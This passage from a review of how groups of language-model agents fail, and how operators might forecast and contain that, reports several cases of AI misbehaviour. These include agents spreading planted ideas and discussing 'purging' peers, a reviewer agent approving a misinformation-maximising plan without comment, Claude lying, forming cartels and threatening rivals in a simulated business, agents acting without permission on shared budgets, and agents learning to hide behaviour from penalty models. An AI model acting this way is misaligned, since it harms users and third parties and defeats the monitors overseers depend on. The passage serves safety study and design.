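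Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations that varied in size (3 to 16 agents), roles and connections, and the gap did not depend strongly on any of these. Changing the model mattered more. The table gives differences in ethics score on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column is the sum of the effects Shen and colleagues estimated.

| Task | Opus 4.1: team minus single agent | Opus 4.5: team minus single agent | Opus 4.5 team minus Opus 4.1 single agent |
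|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.021 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.071 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.017 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in two settings and stayed the same in the third, the news task. A developer who used the gap measured for Opus 4.1 to correct a forecast for Opus 4.5 would have been right about the news task but badly wrong about the consultancy. However, teams running on Opus 4.5 behaved at least as well as a single Opus 4.1 agent on every task, so a better model could offset the harm done by teamwork even where the gap remained.

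The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested showed a gap between working alone and working in teams in only some scenarios. This is weak evidence that those models work well in teams, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even alone and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. All of these models are now out of date.

### Methods for forecasting a group

The most direct way to forecast a group's behaviour is to run the whole group many times in a simulated environment. Repeated runs show the usual spread of outcomes well but are much less informative about rare ones. If 100 runs contain no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, and an operator who used the group 1,000 times a month could see 30 failures a month. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. A simulation also leaves out whatever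 its builders did not think of, such as a shared service that agents could use as a message board.

An operator can instead release a few agents and add more if nothing goes wrong. This staged deployment uses the real environment, but a group just below a threshold can look safe. In the earlier model of noisy agents whose influences add up, the gain is 0.9 with five agents and reaches the threshold of 1 with six. An operator who watched only for failures might see none among five agents and then add the sixth.

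Slower recovery from disturbances could be a warning sign. In the same model, a disturbance common to all the agents takes 1.4 rounds to halve with two agents, 3.1 with four and 6.6 with five. An operator could introduce a small, harmless error at each stage and measure how long the group takes to recover. This method would fail if agents ignored small errors but reacted suddenly to large ones, so it would need testing on language-model agents before anyone relied on it.

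Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, helps find behaviour that a simulation misses. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), experimenters planted self-spreading ideas in small groups of coding agents and redirected the groups towards goals unrelated to their work. The agents also discussed converting or "purging" other agents that had not taken up the idea. After noticing this behaviour, the experimenters could measure how often it occurred.

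*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* proposes a method for monitoring a group of agents while it works, and illustrates it with a system that interprets heart scans. A general triage agent might treat a heart rate of 140 beats a minute as an emergency, while a paediatric agent would correctly classify it as normal for a newborn. The system would record this disagreement in a shared register, along with the evidence, the risk, the earlier uncertainties that led to it and the later conclusions it affects. A coordinating agent could then ask for more evidence, slow the other agents down, restructure their work or call a doctor.

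Such a register would help people trace an error and limit its effects, but it can only record doubts that an agent or check has detected. It also doesn't estimate how likely the group is to fail. The paper's abstract claims better reliability and easier fault diagnosis, but the paper reports no measurements of either.

The forecasts with the best records came from De Marzo and colleagues' formula and Kim and colleagues' statistical model, and were for laboratory runs of narrow tasks. No one seems to have published a comparison between what happened in a deployed group and a forecast made using replicate simulation, staged deployment, red teaming or an uncertainty register.

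### Independent answers and fewer readers

Having agents answer before they see one another's answers can weaken a feedback loop. In the cascade model, this lets a group use everyone's evidence instead of only the first few clues. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reviews experiments that suggest the order matters for language models too. Ping and colleagues found that made-up sources influenced a model more when they appeared with the question than when they appeared after the model had answered.

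The protection depends on what the model has written. The same paper describes an experiment in which Huang planted an earlier answer in a model's context. A correct answer helped the model resist pressure only when its derivation was included. A wrong derivation made the model less likely to accept a correct one later. Asking agents to commit to an answer first could therefore make their early mistakes harder to correct.

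Independent votes also don't help when the decisive facts are divided between agents, as in the earlier example of the two houses. It would be better to collect each agent's facts and reasons, along with its answer, before the discussion. One or two dissenting answers may then reduce conformity, but not reliably. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites studies in which a few correct peers made models conform less on visual tasks, but a single correct ally made most models conform more on multiple-choice questions.

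Operators can also limit how many agents read each message. In the earlier branching model, if each reader has a 30% chance of adopting an error, the error can keep spreading when each message has four readers. With three readers per message, the expected total is ten affected agents, and with two it is 2.5. The limit also slows the spread of useful discoveries and corrections. Comparisons of rings, stars and fully connected teams provide some evidence about these effects, but they don't isolate the effect of the limit because they change message routes as well as the number of readers.

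### Delays and halts

A delay gives people or software time to find an error before other agents act on it. The 2010 trading halt is the best-known example, though it was a single event with no comparison case. There seems to be no controlled test of delays or halts in groups of language-model agents.

Delaying information can make a group less stable. Suppose an agent manages stock in a warehouse and each day corrects 70% of the surplus or shortage it sees. With current figures, a surplus of 100 items falls to 30 the next day and 9 the day after. If the figures are two days old, the agent keeps removing stock after the surplus has gone. Starting from a steady surplus of 100, the warehouse reaches a shortage of 131 on the fourth day and a surplus of about 156 on the ninth, and the swings keep growing. An operator should therefore delay agents' actions but let reports and corrections through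 as quickly as possible.

### Mixed models and coordinators

Agents running on different models are less likely to share every flaw, so Anderson recommends monitoring a group with a model from a different family than the agents. Agents may also influence each other more when they are similar. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites studies in which agents adopted wrong answers more often from sources with a similar identity. Those studies only partly support mixing models, because they concerned identity and group membership rather than the underlying model.

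Mixing models does not always make a group more stable, as Shimao and colleagues showed with their committees. Each model's role also matters. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* reports that only one of the models tested, gpt-20b, was both persuasive as a peer and hard to influence as a judge. Such a model could protect a group from others' errors if it made the final decision, but it would also be good at persuading others to accept its own errors. An operator would need to know how accurate the model was before giving it either role.

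A coordinator can compare the agents' work and stop an error from spreading, but the team experiments showed that it can also pass the error to every agent. Review by other agents can also let errors through. In one run of the news task in Shen and colleagues' study, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program but approved the request without mentioning the conflict. Simple interventions based on review did not close the ethics gap. A reviewer that receives only one part of a job may be no more able to spot the problem than the agent that did the work.

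### Outside checks

An outside check brings in evidence that does not depend on the group, such as the result of running a program or a figure from the original document. However, an agent may not follow the evidence it is given. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studied single handovers in which one agent received both the evidence for a task and another agent's wrong answer. That agent sometimes cited the correct evidence in its reasoning and still adopted the wrong answer. A check is likely to be more reliable if it can block the result, as when software refuses to merge code that fails its tests, than if it only adds another message.

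A label saying that a statement has been checked can mislead agents. *Position Matters More Than Channel* cites a study by Kumar and Chopra in which a note claiming a "verified source" made Qwen3.5-27B abandon 45% of its correct answers. The same kind of note changed fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers. If an operator added such labels to help a group of agents running on Qwen3.5-27B, any agent that could copy the labels would have a powerful way to spread errors.

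### Resisting bad influence and accepting correction

The most encouraging result on harmful spread comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied misaligned ideas passing between agents and, Anderson reports, found the risk easy to mitigate at present. He adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would arise and spread in real groups. An experimenter who plants an idea knows what a filter should look for, but much of what spread in the Hugging Face attack was practical help with a task, which a filter could not easily have separated from ordinary teamwork.

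Methods that help models resist wrong answers from their peers can also make them less receptive to correct ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found this trade-off in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, which tested methods for reducing conformity both with peers that were right and with peers that were wrong.

Suppose an agent disagrees with its peers on 1,000 questions, and that it is right on 600 of them and the peers are right on 400. At first the agent adopts 40% of the peers' wrong answers and 80% of their correct ones, so it ends with 680 correct answers. New instructions reduce these rates to 15% and 50%, which raises its score to 710. But if the peers had been right on 600 questions and the agent on 400, the same change would have lowered its score from 720 to 640. A test that used only wrong peers would have shown a large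 improvement in both cases.

An operator therefore has to know how often an agent's peers will be right before deciding how stubborn the agent should be. That rate can change when the operator adds a better model or gives the group a harder task. Hussain and Nielbo argue that agreement among peers gives no information about the truth, and that only a correct derivation counts as evidence. Step-by-step reasoning can improve both resistance and receptivity when a question has a derivation to check. It helps less with questions that depend on facts an agent cannot look up.

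Training can create the same conflict between performance and robustness. *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2025) compared prompting, training on examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A form of reinforcement learning that included other agents' messages gave the best overall performance but left models less robust to social influence than before. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen this method without noticing the loss of robustness.

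### Better agents or a better environment

Some evidence suggests that better models and ordinary engineering will contain these problems. Opus 4.5 removed most of the ethics gap in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost never misled by the false label. In the song experiment, more capable models also tended to amplify early choices less. Engineers can already test code automatically, restrict access and stop a misbehaving process without a theory of group behaviour.

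However, training that fixes one kind of behaviour can produce another. Anderson describes how Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and to resist exploitation by other agents. In a simulated business competition, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed the training from Opus 4.8. Anderson also warns that adding a model to penalise bad behaviour may teach agents to hide it if it still earns a high reward. Training could therefore make each agent better at its own job while making the group's behaviour worse.

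The opposing view is that safety depends mainly on the environment that agents share, including who sees what, who can stop whom and how one agent's gain affects another's. The advertising example is the strongest evidence for this view. The same two agents, with the same beliefs and the same overseer, both act without permission when they share a budget but wait when their budgets are separate. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that designers could look for arrangements that lead agents to wait, or reward agents for waiting together. Better environments also protect against agents that haven't been trained well.

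The environment is easiest to change when one operator controls it. A company can give its own agents separate budgets, but it cannot set the rules for agents that meet on a public website or work for different employers. Shen and colleagues' results are also evidence against a purely environmental explanation, because changing the model reduced the gap while changing the team's structure did little. But they varied only a few features of the environment and left the conflict between profit and ethics in place.

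An experiment that could be run now would help distinguish the two views. Researchers could give an older and a newer model the same team task, first with the usual division of work and then with a rule that every agent sees the ethical constraints and any agent can halt the project. If the newer model behaved well under both arrangements, better agents would be enough for that task. If both models behaved well only under the new rule, the environment would be the more important cause.
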